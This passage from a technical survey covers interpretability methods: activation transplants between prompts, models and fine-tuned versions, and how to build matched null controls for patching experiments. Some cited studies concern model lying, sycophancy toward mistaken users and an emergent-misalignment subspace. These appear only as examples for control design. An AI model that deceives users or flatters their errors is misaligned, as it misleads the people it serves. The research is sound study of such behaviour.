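Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that pass the usual checks also pass a transplant. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all tuned to follow instructions. Each model answered five kinds of question, about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 questions of each kind. Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

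- Necessity: setting a head's output to zero damages one kind of question more than the others. The study selected up to five heads in this way for each combination of model and question type.
- Decodability: a probe can read the type of question or the requested operation from the head's output.
- Same-prompt repair: after zeroing the head, restoring its original output repairs the damage. Restoring it only over the prompt or only over the answer shows when the model needs it.
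- Cross-prompt transfer: the head's output from one prompt makes a different prompt produce the result of the donor's operation.

The experiments covered three models and six types of question, including factual questions that served as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type, some heads had clearly selective effects. Probes on the selected heads identified the question type with 76% to 93% accuracy. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations without factual questions received the full transplant test with matched controls, though these covered all three models and all five remaining question types.

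Clock-time questions in Qwen looked promising. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. For the leading head, 0.0, restoring its output at prompt positions recovered 82% of the loss, while restoring it at answer positions recovered only 6%. The head therefore had most of its effect before the model began to answer, as expected of a head that selects the operation.

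Quirke then copied this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. A control donor that also asked for subtraction, in a different surface form, raised the score by 1.338. That donor had no addition to transfer, so the head must have carried something broader about the donor's prompt. Impossible answers and distractors in the right format also became more likely.

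The other heads and sets of heads that had repaired damage at prompt positions also failed the transplant.

| Model and question type | Site | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in log probability of the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | head 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (same-computation control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | head 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | head 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
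| Llama, comparison | head 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | head 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | head 8.1 | 0.95 | Controls moved about as much |
| Mistral, comparison | five heads | 0.83 | Controls moved about as much |

Each repair score is a fraction of the original damage, which was sometimes small. Zeroing Llama's head 0.5 lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.118, a fall of about 11% in its probability. A head with so little influence could hardly reverse an answer by itself, whatever information it carries. The five Mistral heads for dates give stronger evidence, because zeroing them lowered the log probability by 0.901 and transplanting them still had no effect.

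The study also shows why a rise in score is not enough to establish mediation. A set of directions in Qwen's head 14.15 carried information about ordering across numbers, letters and dates. When Quirke added the corresponding signal at layer 18, the log probability of the donor's answer rose by up to 0.222, and the rise grew steadily with the strength of the intervention. But no answer changed on ten questions where the model gave competing answers nearly equal probability. Donors with the same answer but a different operation sometimes produced a similar rise.

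The right control donor depends on the claim. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each transplant with two controls: a transplant from a donor that demonstrates the same rule with different tokens, and a transplant of the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. It attributes the effect to the circuit only if the matched donor outperforms both. But if the claim is that the heads carry an abstract rule, a donor with the same rule and different tokens should work about as well as the matched donor, and its success would support the claim.

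### Could the test have detected a transferable state?

A failed transplant is weak evidence against a transferable state if the method would have failed even with one present. A positive control checks for this by applying the same method where a transferable state is known to exist, and Quirke ran two such controls.

The first experiment inserted a function vector for a comparison task into Qwen prompts that did not specify the task. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800, so this kind of intervention can work in a real model. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector had no effect, and the success rate stayed at 0.00. Supplying a missing instruction is evidently easier than overriding an existing one, which all the failed head transplants had to do.

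The second control therefore tested overriding in a two-layer transformer trained to add and subtract modulo 10. Quirke trained it three times from different random starting points. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the chosen operation compactly in the residual stream at the token that named it. In that version, adding the average difference between the two operations raised the override rate from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random direction of the same length. The other two versions had no compact state to detect, so they provide no evidence for or against the method.

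Neither control matches the main experiment, because one involved no competing instruction and the other used a toy model and a direction in the residual stream. Quirke has no example of a real attention head that could override an explicit instruction, and so does not conclude that the tested models lack a transferable state.

### What a failed transplant can rule out

A failed transplant can still limit how large an effect could be, if the experiment includes suitable checks. Quirke tested whether Qwen has a transferable state for the inner operation in problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. A direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished plus from minus, and Quirke added it while the model generated its answer. The run counted only if Qwen solved enough problems without the intervention, and if some intervention strength measurably changed the output while leaving answers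 intact on problems that already used the target operation.

The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of no successes in 32 independent trials would be $(1-p)^{32}$, which is 2.5% at $p = 0.109$, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. An effect of 0.30, the size Quirke had specified in advance, is therefore very unlikely for this direction, layer and way of generating answers. The result was the same for $(a \pm b) + c$.

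This limit needs qualification because the intervention strongly affected the output in only one of the two directions in the multiplication problems. The null result in the other direction therefore carries less weight. The test also had no positive control at the chosen layer. An attempt to repeat it in Llama failed before any injection, so it provides no evidence either way.

The failed head transplants have even more possible explanations. The instruction might be spread across many heads, or lie in the MLP layers or the residual stream. The recipient prompt also contains its own instruction, which the unpatched heads continue to process. A head that carries an essential part of the instruction could fail this test because the rest of the network does not supply what the head depends on, which is also why restoring an S-inhibition head in an unrelated sentence had almost no effect. The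 failures do count against the claim that one of these heads is enough to switch the operation in these prompts.

### Between models of different sizes

Moving a state between models is harder than moving it between prompts, because the models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions and use different coordinates. Researchers usually run both models on the same text and train a map that predicts the receiving model's activations from the sending model's. They then apply the map to a new activation from the sending model and write the result into the receiving model.

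*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested transplantation between two Pythia models. It used a linear map from layer 8 of a 160-million-parameter model to layer 16 of a 410-million-parameter model, both about two thirds of the way through. The map seemed accurate, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 between translated and real activations, where 1 means the same direction. The table gives the share of 396 multi-step reasoning questions for which the larger model's output contained the right answer.

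| Intervention on the receiver | Right answer present |
|---|---|
| None | 8.84% |
| Replace the state with the receiver's own | 8.84% |
| Add a weak translated state | 9.26% |
| Replace the state with the translated one | 0.25% |
| Replace it after correcting the length | 0.76% |
| Replace it with a translated state from another question | 0.52% (383 questions) |
| Replace it with a random vector of normal length | 0.00% |

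The second row shows that the patching code did no damage by itself. The translated vectors were far too short, with an average length of about 0.85 compared with about 68.70 for the receiver's own vectors, but correcting their length barely helped. The small gain from adding a weak state was within the margin of error.

These results show that the translated states were poor replacements. They tell us less about whether the states contained useful content, because the receiver had already read the whole question and its context. When the smaller model passed on its information as text, the receiver scored 8.33%, no better than with no help, so the smaller model may have had nothing useful to contribute. Replacement also eliminated almost all correct answers, so comparing the right question's state with another question's can reveal very little.

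A high cosine similarity is weak evidence that a map preserves meaning. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that averaged activations had a similarity of almost 1 even for random pairs of words, because one early token with a huge activation dominated the average. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore excluded that token and used a stricter test, checking whether a translated state was closer to the receiver's state for the same question than to its states for 19 others.

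This study, published in August 2026 and revised that November, fixed its success criteria in advance. It trained a small neural network to translate between middle layers, then wrote the translated state into a receiver whose prompt was only "Answer:" and which generated 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the activations for this text were closest to those for the original question, out of 20 possibilities. Each pair of models had 30 trials, from 10 questions with three random seeds each. In the control, the injected state came from a fixed wrong question.

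| Sender and receiver | Translated state matches the right question | Generated text matches it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Translation worked about equally well for all three pairs, but only one pair showed an effect on the generated text. In that pair, 7 of 30 trials succeeded (p = 0.047 after correcting for testing three pairs). This p-value assumes the trials are independent, but the seven successes could have come from as few as three questions, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

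The successful trials usually did not transfer the answer either. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. After receiving the state for a question about the wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about the number of legs on animals. Something about the topic or form of the question influenced the output, but these results would not meet Quirke's requirement that the answer change to the one the donor's state should produce. The failures with Mistral-7B have several possible causes, including the model's size, the reduced numerical precision of its weights and the choice of layer.

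### Between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Researchers can avoid translation by comparing a base model with a further-trained version of it, because the two share an architecture and usually have similar internal coordinates. In fixed-input patching, both models receive the same prompt, and the researcher copies activations from one into the other. Any difference between the activations must then come from the further training.

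*Weight Patching* identifies a limitation of this approach. An activation from the fine-tuned model reflects what its earlier layers have done, so a head can appear important because it passes on a change made elsewhere. The study therefore also copies a head's or neuron's fine-tuned weights into the base model, where the component still receives the base model's signals. If copying the activation restores the behaviour but copying the weights does not, the component is probably a relay. For instruction following, the weight transplants pointed to components in early layers as likely sources, while heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and passed on their signals.

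The token position also matters. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and measured their sensitivity on a scale where 0 is chance and a negative score means ranking the texts the wrong way round. For summaries of textbook chapters, the first stage of fine-tuning lowered the score of Apertus, an open model, from 0.43 to −0.04.

Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's layer 16 states for the text left it near chance, at −0.11. The reverse swap left the base model at 0.43. Swapping the states for the question that followed the text transferred the full difference in both directions. OLMo 2, another open model, showed the same pattern. So from layer 16 onwards, the change was in how the models processed the question. The results of swaps at layer 8 were less clear.

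Laubrock also built hybrids with the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. One hybrid, with the first eight layers from the fine-tuned Apertus and the rest from the base model, scored −0.50, lower than either original. Another, with only the first layer from the fine-tuned version, scored 0.73, higher than either original. On a control task about the truth of factual statements, the Apertus hybrids stayed within 0.02 of the originals' range. But both originals performed well on that task, and small disturbances can more easily reorder judgments that are close to chance. A change after a transplant may therefore result from mixing the two models, so researchers should compare the hybrid with both originals.

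Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, show how much a result can depend on the exact directions copied. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on calendar arithmetic, such as naming the month four months after June. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%, and training only the internal representation of the two numbers in the question raised it to 73.3%. Both methods sharpened the expected circular patterns in the activations. Yet copying these patterns into the base model at layer 18 raised accuracy only to 37.3%, about as much as copying random directions.

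The researchers then copied the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most, at the same layer and token. This raised accuracy to 65.5% for the first method and 68.9% for the second. They describe this as 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned models' performance, but the gain is 82% to 88% of the fine-tuned models' improvement over the base model. They chose and tested the directions on the same prompts, which could make the result somewhat too favourable. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because they capture little of the difference between the models and so change the activation much less.

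Further transplants tested what the 16 directions carry. Replacing each state with the average for all questions with the same sum still gave accuracies of 62.9% and 60.5%. Using the average for questions that added the same number of months gave only 38.5% and 22.2%. The successful transplant seems to have carried mainly the sum, while the failed one had copied the representations of the two numbers being added. Layer 18 may have been too late to correct those numbers, because the model had already begun to use them.

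## Building a matched null

Writing almost any foreign activation into a network changes its output somewhat, whatever the activation represents. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a random direction to OLMo's activations while it wrote stories lowered a measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 points at twice the strength. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random perturbations pushed some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. This side effect can also run in the opposite direction to the intended effect. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, random vectors lowered the grade in all 20 runs, while the vector under test raised it.

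The raw effect of a patch is weak evidence that a particular variable caused that effect. A matched null is a control intervention that resembles the real patch in every respect that could change the output, except that it does not carry the variable under test. The generic effect is the part of the patch's effect that the null reproduces, and the specific excess is the rest.

Because no null matches everything, Eftekharizadeh (2026, *What Would Falsify It?*) asks researchers to match the relevant properties as closely as the construction permits, remove the identity of the variable, and then measure and report any remaining mismatch.

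### From a list of confounds to a p-value

1. List the ways in which the patch could move the output without carrying the variable. Examples are the number of components it replaces, their layers, the size of the change, the donor's answer, and any fitting that produced the patched direction.
2. Hold these properties at the values they have in the real patch.
3. Draw K nulls at random from everything that meets these conditions.
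4. Run each null on the same prompts, with the same code and outcome measure.
5. Report the real effect, the average null effect, the difference between them, and the rank p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of nulls with an effect at least as large}}{K + 1}$$

Suppose patching four heads raises the logit difference by 1.20. A researcher draws and patches 99 other sets of four heads from the same layers. Patching these sets raises the logit difference by 0.45 on average, and two of them raise it by 1.20 or more. The generic effect is 0.45, the specific excess is 1.20 − 0.45 = 0.75, and p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03.

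The formula adds 1 to count the real patch among the K + 1 draws. If the chosen heads were just another draw from the pool, an assumption called exchangeability, they would be equally likely to take any rank and would land in the top three 3% of the time. The result applies only to this pool and these prompts.

The number of nulls limits how small p can be. With 19 nulls, for example, p cannot fall below 0.05. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared one direction with three families of nulls at a threshold of 0.01. Correcting for three comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so with 100 draws per family it could not fall below 3/101, or about 0.03. Reaching the threshold took at least 299 draws per family, and the paper used 320. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* used a single random draw, which shows the effect of one random direction but not how much the effect varies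 across random directions.

The table sorts nulls by the part of the experiment they replace. A null rules out an explanation only if the real patch clearly outperforms that null.

| What the null replaces | How to build it | Explanation it can rule out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pathway | Random heads, neurons or paths matched on layer, kind, number, length and generic importance | Any components of this sort would do as much | Whether the chosen components carry this variable or another one |
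| The donor's computation | A donor with the same answer but a different computation | The patch carries the answer | Other differences between the two computations' prompts |
| The donor's surface form | A donor with the same computation in another context | The patch carries broad context | Features that change along with the computation |
| The donor's words | The same rule with different tokens | The effect comes from the rule alone | Which of the particular words matter, and why |
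| The donor's content | Neutral text of the same length | Any foreign activation would do | Anything else that sets the real text apart from neutral text |
| The direction | A random vector of the same length | Any push of this size would do | Directions that the network uses heavily |
| The direction | A random vector with the covariance of real activations | Any natural direction would do | Effects of the fitting procedure |
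| The direction | The same fitting procedure on scrambled labels | The procedure itself produces the effect | Properties that scrambling changes besides the labels |
| Nothing | A patch that should leave the run unchanged | The patching code disturbs the model | Every explanation that involves a different donor |

### Random heads and neurons

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tested heads that complete abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the third token repeats the first. It copied these heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example. For the null, it copied outputs from the same number of heads outside the circuit, at the same positions. The table gives accuracy on ABA patterns over 200 prompts.

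| Model | Unpatched | Circuit heads patched | Random heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |

The circuit heads clearly outperform the null of random heads in all three models, but the null can also raise or lower accuracy. In Llama, it accounts for 7 of the 35 points gained. In Gemma, it reduces accuracy, so the specific excess (78.5 points) is larger than the raw gain (71 points). When the null is harmful, the excess includes the damage the circuit avoids as well as the improvement it produces, so a researcher should report both the raw gain and the excess.

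These nulls matched the number of heads but not their layers or general importance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) shows how much a further match can matter. It zeroed the heads that models use both for lying and for agreeing with a user's mistake, and measured the change in a logit difference. One null zeroed the same number of random heads. A stricter null also matched the norm of the heads' output matrices, a measure of how strongly a head can write to the residual stream.

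In Mistral-7B, the chosen heads moved the logit difference by 0.45. Heads matched on norm moved it by 0.31, about two thirds as much, while heads matched only on number moved it by 0.01. A null matched only on number therefore makes the effect look too specific. In Mixtral-8x7B, matching on norm raised the null effect from 0.73 to 2.98, compared with 8.47 for the chosen heads. The norm of a weight matrix is still only a proxy for how strongly a head wrote on these prompts, because it describes how strongly the head could write.

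In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) built matched nulls into a working system for detecting when a reasoning model can safely stop generating. Such models often continue after they have stated an answer. In Qwen3-8B, they identified 256 neurons in the last eight MLP layers whose removal made the model more inclined to stop. They excluded neurons that the model needed to complete an answer. Their outcome measure was the stop margin, which is the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit of any other token.

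Once the model has stated an answer, the system measures this margin four times: undisturbed ($h_B$), with the chosen neurons set to zero ($h_T$), and with each of two random sets set to zero ($h_{R_1}$ and $h_{R_2}$). The random sets contain the same number of neurons in each layer. It then computes

$$c = h_T - \max(h_{R_1}, h_{R_2}), \qquad d = \max_i |h_{R_i} - h_B|$$

If the model does not already prefer to stop, the system accepts the answer only when $c$ is at least 6 and $d$ is at most 0.75. The condition on $c$ compares the chosen neurons with the stronger null, which is stricter than comparing them with the average one. But the strongest of many nulls tends to be stronger than the strongest of a few, so a researcher must fix the number of nulls in advance. The condition on $d$ excludes moments when the model reacts strongly to any disturbance.

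On 512 attempts at held-out mathematics problems, the system stopped early 86 times after such a probe, always with a correct answer. It saved an average of 99.55 token-generation steps per attempt, or 2.6%. As a further control, Qi and Jiang ran the same system with a third random set in place of the chosen neurons. The real system used an average of 101.72 fewer steps per attempt than this sham, so the sham added about two steps.

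The comparison with random neurons shows that the chosen neurons influence stopping, but not what they represent. On multiple-choice questions, the size of the response distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 71 of 190 early stops kept a wrong answer. Qi and Jiang conclude that the response measures how settled the model's answer is, not whether it is right.

### Random circuits

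Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, extended pathway nulls from sets of heads to whole circuits. They built each random circuit from random walks along the network's connections from input to output, adding walks until the circuit reached a chosen size. For each published circuit, they drew 100 random ones and tested whether the published circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than 90% of them.

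The circuits for IOI and the greater-than task passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. The circuits for induction and for completing the documentation of a Python function ("Docstring") passed against random circuits with 30% of the connections. Published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary. Larger random circuits make the test harder to pass, partly because more of them contain the whole circuit under test. If a circuit accounted for all of the behaviour, random circuits should match it about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the Docstring circuit.

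To test for unnecessary connections, Shi and colleagues needed to know how much removing a useless connection changes the output. They did not yet know which connections in the published circuit were useless, so they added a random path to it, creating an "inflated" circuit, and then removed one of the added connections. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times to get a null distribution. A connection in the published circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not clearly cause a larger change than removing an added one.

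They also tested whether each circuit performed as well as the full model and whether the rest of the model retained information about the task after they removed the circuit. The table gives the results for all six circuits.

| Circuit | As good as the full model? | No task information left outside it? | No unnecessary connections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr program that reverses a sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
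| Tracr program that computes a proportion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | No | No | Inconsistent |
| IOI | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | No | No | No |

The two Tracr circuits are correct by construction, so their success shows that a true circuit can pass. A "yes" in the middle column means only that the test detected no remaining information. Docstring passes the last test in the paper's main results, but in the appendix fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the null. The null for this circuit was also very weak, because removing an added connection changed almost nothing. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss.

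The inflated-circuit null assumes that the added path is useless. If the path carries real information, the null becomes too strong, and necessary connections may look unnecessary.

### Other donors

A donor null keeps the site and the components but changes the prompt that supplies the activation. Quirke's transplants included some of these controls, such as donors that shared only the computation or only the answer.

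*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) shows how much the choice of null can change the conclusion. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tasks such as naming the next or previous item in a sequence of 16 numbers or letters. To transfer "previous" from numbers to letters, Shan ran the model on the number 3 with each instruction and subtracted the activation for "next" from the activation for "previous". Adding this difference when the model is asked for the letter after "i" should change its answer from "j" to "h". Because 3 and "i" are at different positions in their sequences, the patch can't succeed by copying the answer from the number run.

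Each real patch was compared with 32 random vectors of the same length as the real one, and with one null built the same way from a different pair of operations. The outcome was the shift in preference between the two answers, divided by the shift that the instruction itself produces.

| Intervention | Both directions | Numbers to letters | Letters to numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct operations | 55% | 60% | 51% |
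| Wrong operations | 29% | 23% | 35% |
| Random vectors, average | 3% | 5% | 2% |

The effect looks 94% specific against random vectors but only 48% specific against the wrong operations. The second figure may be too low, because a wrong pair of operations can still push the model away from "next", which alone would favour "previous" in this measure. The specific excess was clearly above zero against both nulls. This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, domain and operation to pass in each of two separate datasets, so it is evidence for one transfer in one model.

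*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used donors with the same rule but different tokens to test the group of heads thought to carry the pattern. In Llama, these donors raised one-example accuracy on ABA from 59.5% to 83.0%, the same gain as donors with matching tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, they produced 69% and 52% of the matched donors' gain. These heads therefore seem to carry the rule abstractly in Llama, and along with some information about the particular tokens in Gemma and Qwen.

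A null can also replace just one part of a patch. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studies prompts that give familiar words new meanings, and its main patch restores activations at three positions. One control took only the activation for the new meaning from another item and kept the other two matched. For every item in every model, average recovery over ten such donors was lower than recovery with the item's own activation. The content at that position therefore mattered, beyond the presence of a plausible activation.

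For neutral text, Eftekharizadeh recommends replacing the passage that carries the variable with filler of the same token length, because deleting the passage would misalign the later tokens.

### Other directions

Many experiments add or remove a direction in the residual stream instead of copying a whole state. For these, the most common null is a random vector of the same length. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), moving an activation halfway towards its value on a clean prompt corrected 51% of 72 failures, while random vectors of the same length corrected 3%. No other step of that length could bring the activation as close to its clean value, so the result shows that the direction matters but not which information in it corrected the failures.

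Random vectors are also an easy null to outperform. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction under test and to any other direction that matters to the model. One alternative is to draw vectors with the same covariance as real activations, so that they vary most where activations do. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) does this by subtracting one randomly chosen activation from another. The result resembles a learned direction, except that the two prompts behind it do not form a meaningful contrast. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) warns against using the difference between a random activation and the one being patched. That difference includes the negative of the current activation, so adding it partly erases that activation.

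Directions learned for other purposes make an even stricter null. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for one task with other directions scaled to the same length. In Llama, only the target direction had the intended effect. In Qwen, a random direction had a weaker effect than the target, but the target was not the only learned direction with the intended effect. A comparison with a random direction alone would have missed this.

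The strictest null in common use scrambles the labels and repeats the whole fitting procedure. If the resulting direction works as well as the original, the effect came from the procedure or the data rather than the variable. In Eftekharizadeh's study, a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of an effect that had passed a covariance-matched null.

Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of null for a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less likely to agree with users who are wrong). The direction was the average difference between activations on paired examples with and without the behaviour. The nulls were random vectors, random combinations of the eight main directions of variation in the activations, and directions rebuilt from the same pairs after reversing the sign of some differences at random.

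They did not match the nulls on length, because vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. For a small change of strength $c$ along a direction $v$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. Matching length leaves $v^\top F v$ free to vary. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the strength of every direction until it caused the same divergence on unrelated text. The real direction's average effect was 4.23 logits.

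| Null | 95th percentile of null effects | Nulls at least as large as the real effect | Corrected p | Nulls with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Randomly reversed pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The direction passed against the first two nulls at the 0.01 threshold and failed against the third. But the last column shows that many of the rebuilt directions closely resembled the original. All four that matched the original's effect had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they still contained the variable under test.

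Suppose, as an extreme case, that every pair differs in exactly the same direction. Reversing some pairs at random and averaging gives a vector that points either along that direction or exactly opposite to it. Scaling this vector back to full strength recreates the original direction about half the time, so the real effect can't stand out from the null, however specific it is. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because scaling undoes the shrinkage that averaging causes. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how closely each null direction aligns with the real one.

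A direction that passes all these tests may still have other effects, because the nulls test only whether the target behaviour depends on that direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared steering directions for seven behaviours in four models with random, scrambled-label and KL-matched nulls. The real directions changed the target behaviours substantially more than the nulls did, but some also damaged abilities that Raj had not protected when choosing the steering strength.

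### Realised edit size

Two directions of the same length can produce edits of very different sizes. Erasing a unit direction $v$ from a state $h$ removes only the part of $h$ that lies along it. If that part has length 6 for a learned direction and 0.3 for a random one, the real edit is 20 times as large as the null edit, even though both directions have length 1. The realised edit size is how far the intervention actually moved the activation:

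$$\text{erasing: } |\langle h, v\rangle| \qquad\qquad \text{replacing: } |\langle h_{\text{donor}} - h,\ v\rangle|$$

Learned directions tend to lie where activations vary most, so edits along random directions are usually smaller. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions captured 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance in five sets of activations, while random directions captured 0.05% to 0.26% on average. Variance grows with the square of distance, so the typical displacement along a learned direction was roughly 2.5 to 10 times as large as along a random one.

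The same problem affects removing several directions at once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small subspace from a stream with 5,120 dimensions and compared it with a random subspace of the same rank. A random subspace of, say, ten dimensions would contain about 0.2% of the state's squared length, and the real one contained much more. The paper acknowledges that this comparison cannot distinguish the effect of removing this particular subspace from the effect of removing any subspace that the model uses heavily.

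One remedy is to scale each null edit after measuring how much it changed the activation. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) subtracts the original activation from the patched one, scales this difference to the size of the real edit, and requires the two sizes to agree within 0.1% after rounding. If the null did not change the activation, it cannot be scaled to match, and the comparison is excluded. When a patch covers several tokens, one can match the total size or the size at each position. If only the total is matched, most of the null edit could fall on one token while the real edit is spread over many. *RolloutFaith* (2026), which studies models that predict video frames, matches the size of its random edits every time the intervention acts.

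Scaling up an erasure can stop it from being an erasure. Multiplying the null edit in the example by 20 pushes the state far past zero along the random direction. Instead of scaling, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features to the null one at a time until removing them would take about as much from the residual stream as removing the features under test. Each null is then still a removal, and of the right size, although it may involve more features than the removal under test.

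### Patches that should do nothing

No-op patches run the whole procedure without changing any information. For every real patch, Shan added a vector of zeros, applied an intervention that returns its input, and replaced the activation with itself, both directly and from a saved copy. All 1,344 no-op patches had exactly zero effect. A nonzero result would have revealed a fault such as a rounding error or a patch at the wrong layer. *RolloutFaith* applies the same idea to learned editing methods by asking them to preserve an image's current description, which reveals unrequested edits.

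These tests can't detect errors that arise only when the donor and recipient differ. For example, patching a prompt with its own activations can't reveal that the real donor's tokens are misaligned with the prompt's tokens.

### Choosing the pool

Null sets for a pathway often include components that do mediate the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has 23 heads besides the three name movers, so 42% of random sets of three heads that exclude the name movers contain at least one of those 23. Matching by layer makes the problem worse here, because many of the backup and negative name movers are in the same layers as the name movers. A matched set has two heads from layer 9 and one from layer 10, and 66% of such sets contain at least one backup or negative name mover. Name movers that fail to outperform these sets may still mediate the behaviour.

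Excluding all suspected mediators creates the opposite problem. If a researcher selects the heads with the largest effects and draws nulls from the rest, the selected heads will show larger effects than the nulls on the same data even when all the differences are noise. Shi and colleagues reported that removing each of the four circuits found in trained models did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the connections outside it. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model, the difference remained significant for all but Docstring.

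Other null controls are so unlikely to have an effect that finding none is weak evidence. Galeone and colleagues removed code fences from Gemma's output by adding a direction built from the output weights for the two competing tokens. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect. But the added vector was only 0.6% of the activation's length, and a random vector that small would hardly change the two tokens' relative scores. A more informative control used ten directions built in the same way from irrelevant pairs of tokens, and these had no effect either.

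A null intervention that barely affects the behaviour is more convincing if it demonstrably changed the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), erasing a random direction altered 42 of 50 texts in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but barely changed how often the behaviour occurred. The outcome measure must also be able to register an effect. When *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* patched random heads into prompts with no examples, Gemma's accuracy on ABA went from 1.0% to 0.5%. Accuracy that low can hardly fall further, so it could hide harm that logits would show.

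Matching a null too closely can remove the effect under test. The randomly reversed pairs of Luo and colleagues retained much of the original direction, and Shan's wrong operations may have retained part of the right one. Matching on generic importance carries a similar risk. If a researcher measures importance by the damage each head causes on the task prompts, a null with the same importance has nearly the same effect by construction. Measuring importance on unrelated text is safer, as Luo and colleagues did when they matched the disturbance that each direction causes.

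A positive control can show whether a known effect can still beat a strict null. Luo and colleagues tested a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, which nobody would expect a random direction to do. It passed against all three kinds of null in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For this test, they reversed exactly half of the pairs in every block of 16, which cancels whatever all the pairs have in common. A slight departure from exchangeability would still have overturned either result.

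## Computing the mediated fraction

A patch that raises the logit difference by 1.2 may restore most of a behaviour or very little of it, depending on how far apart the clean and corrupted runs were. Researchers therefore usually divide the patch effect by the total effect. For a denoising patch, which writes a clean activation into the corrupted run, the mediated fraction is

$$F_{\text{denoise}} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

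For a noising patch, which writes a corrupted activation into the clean run, it is

$$F_{\text{noise}} = \frac{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{patched}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

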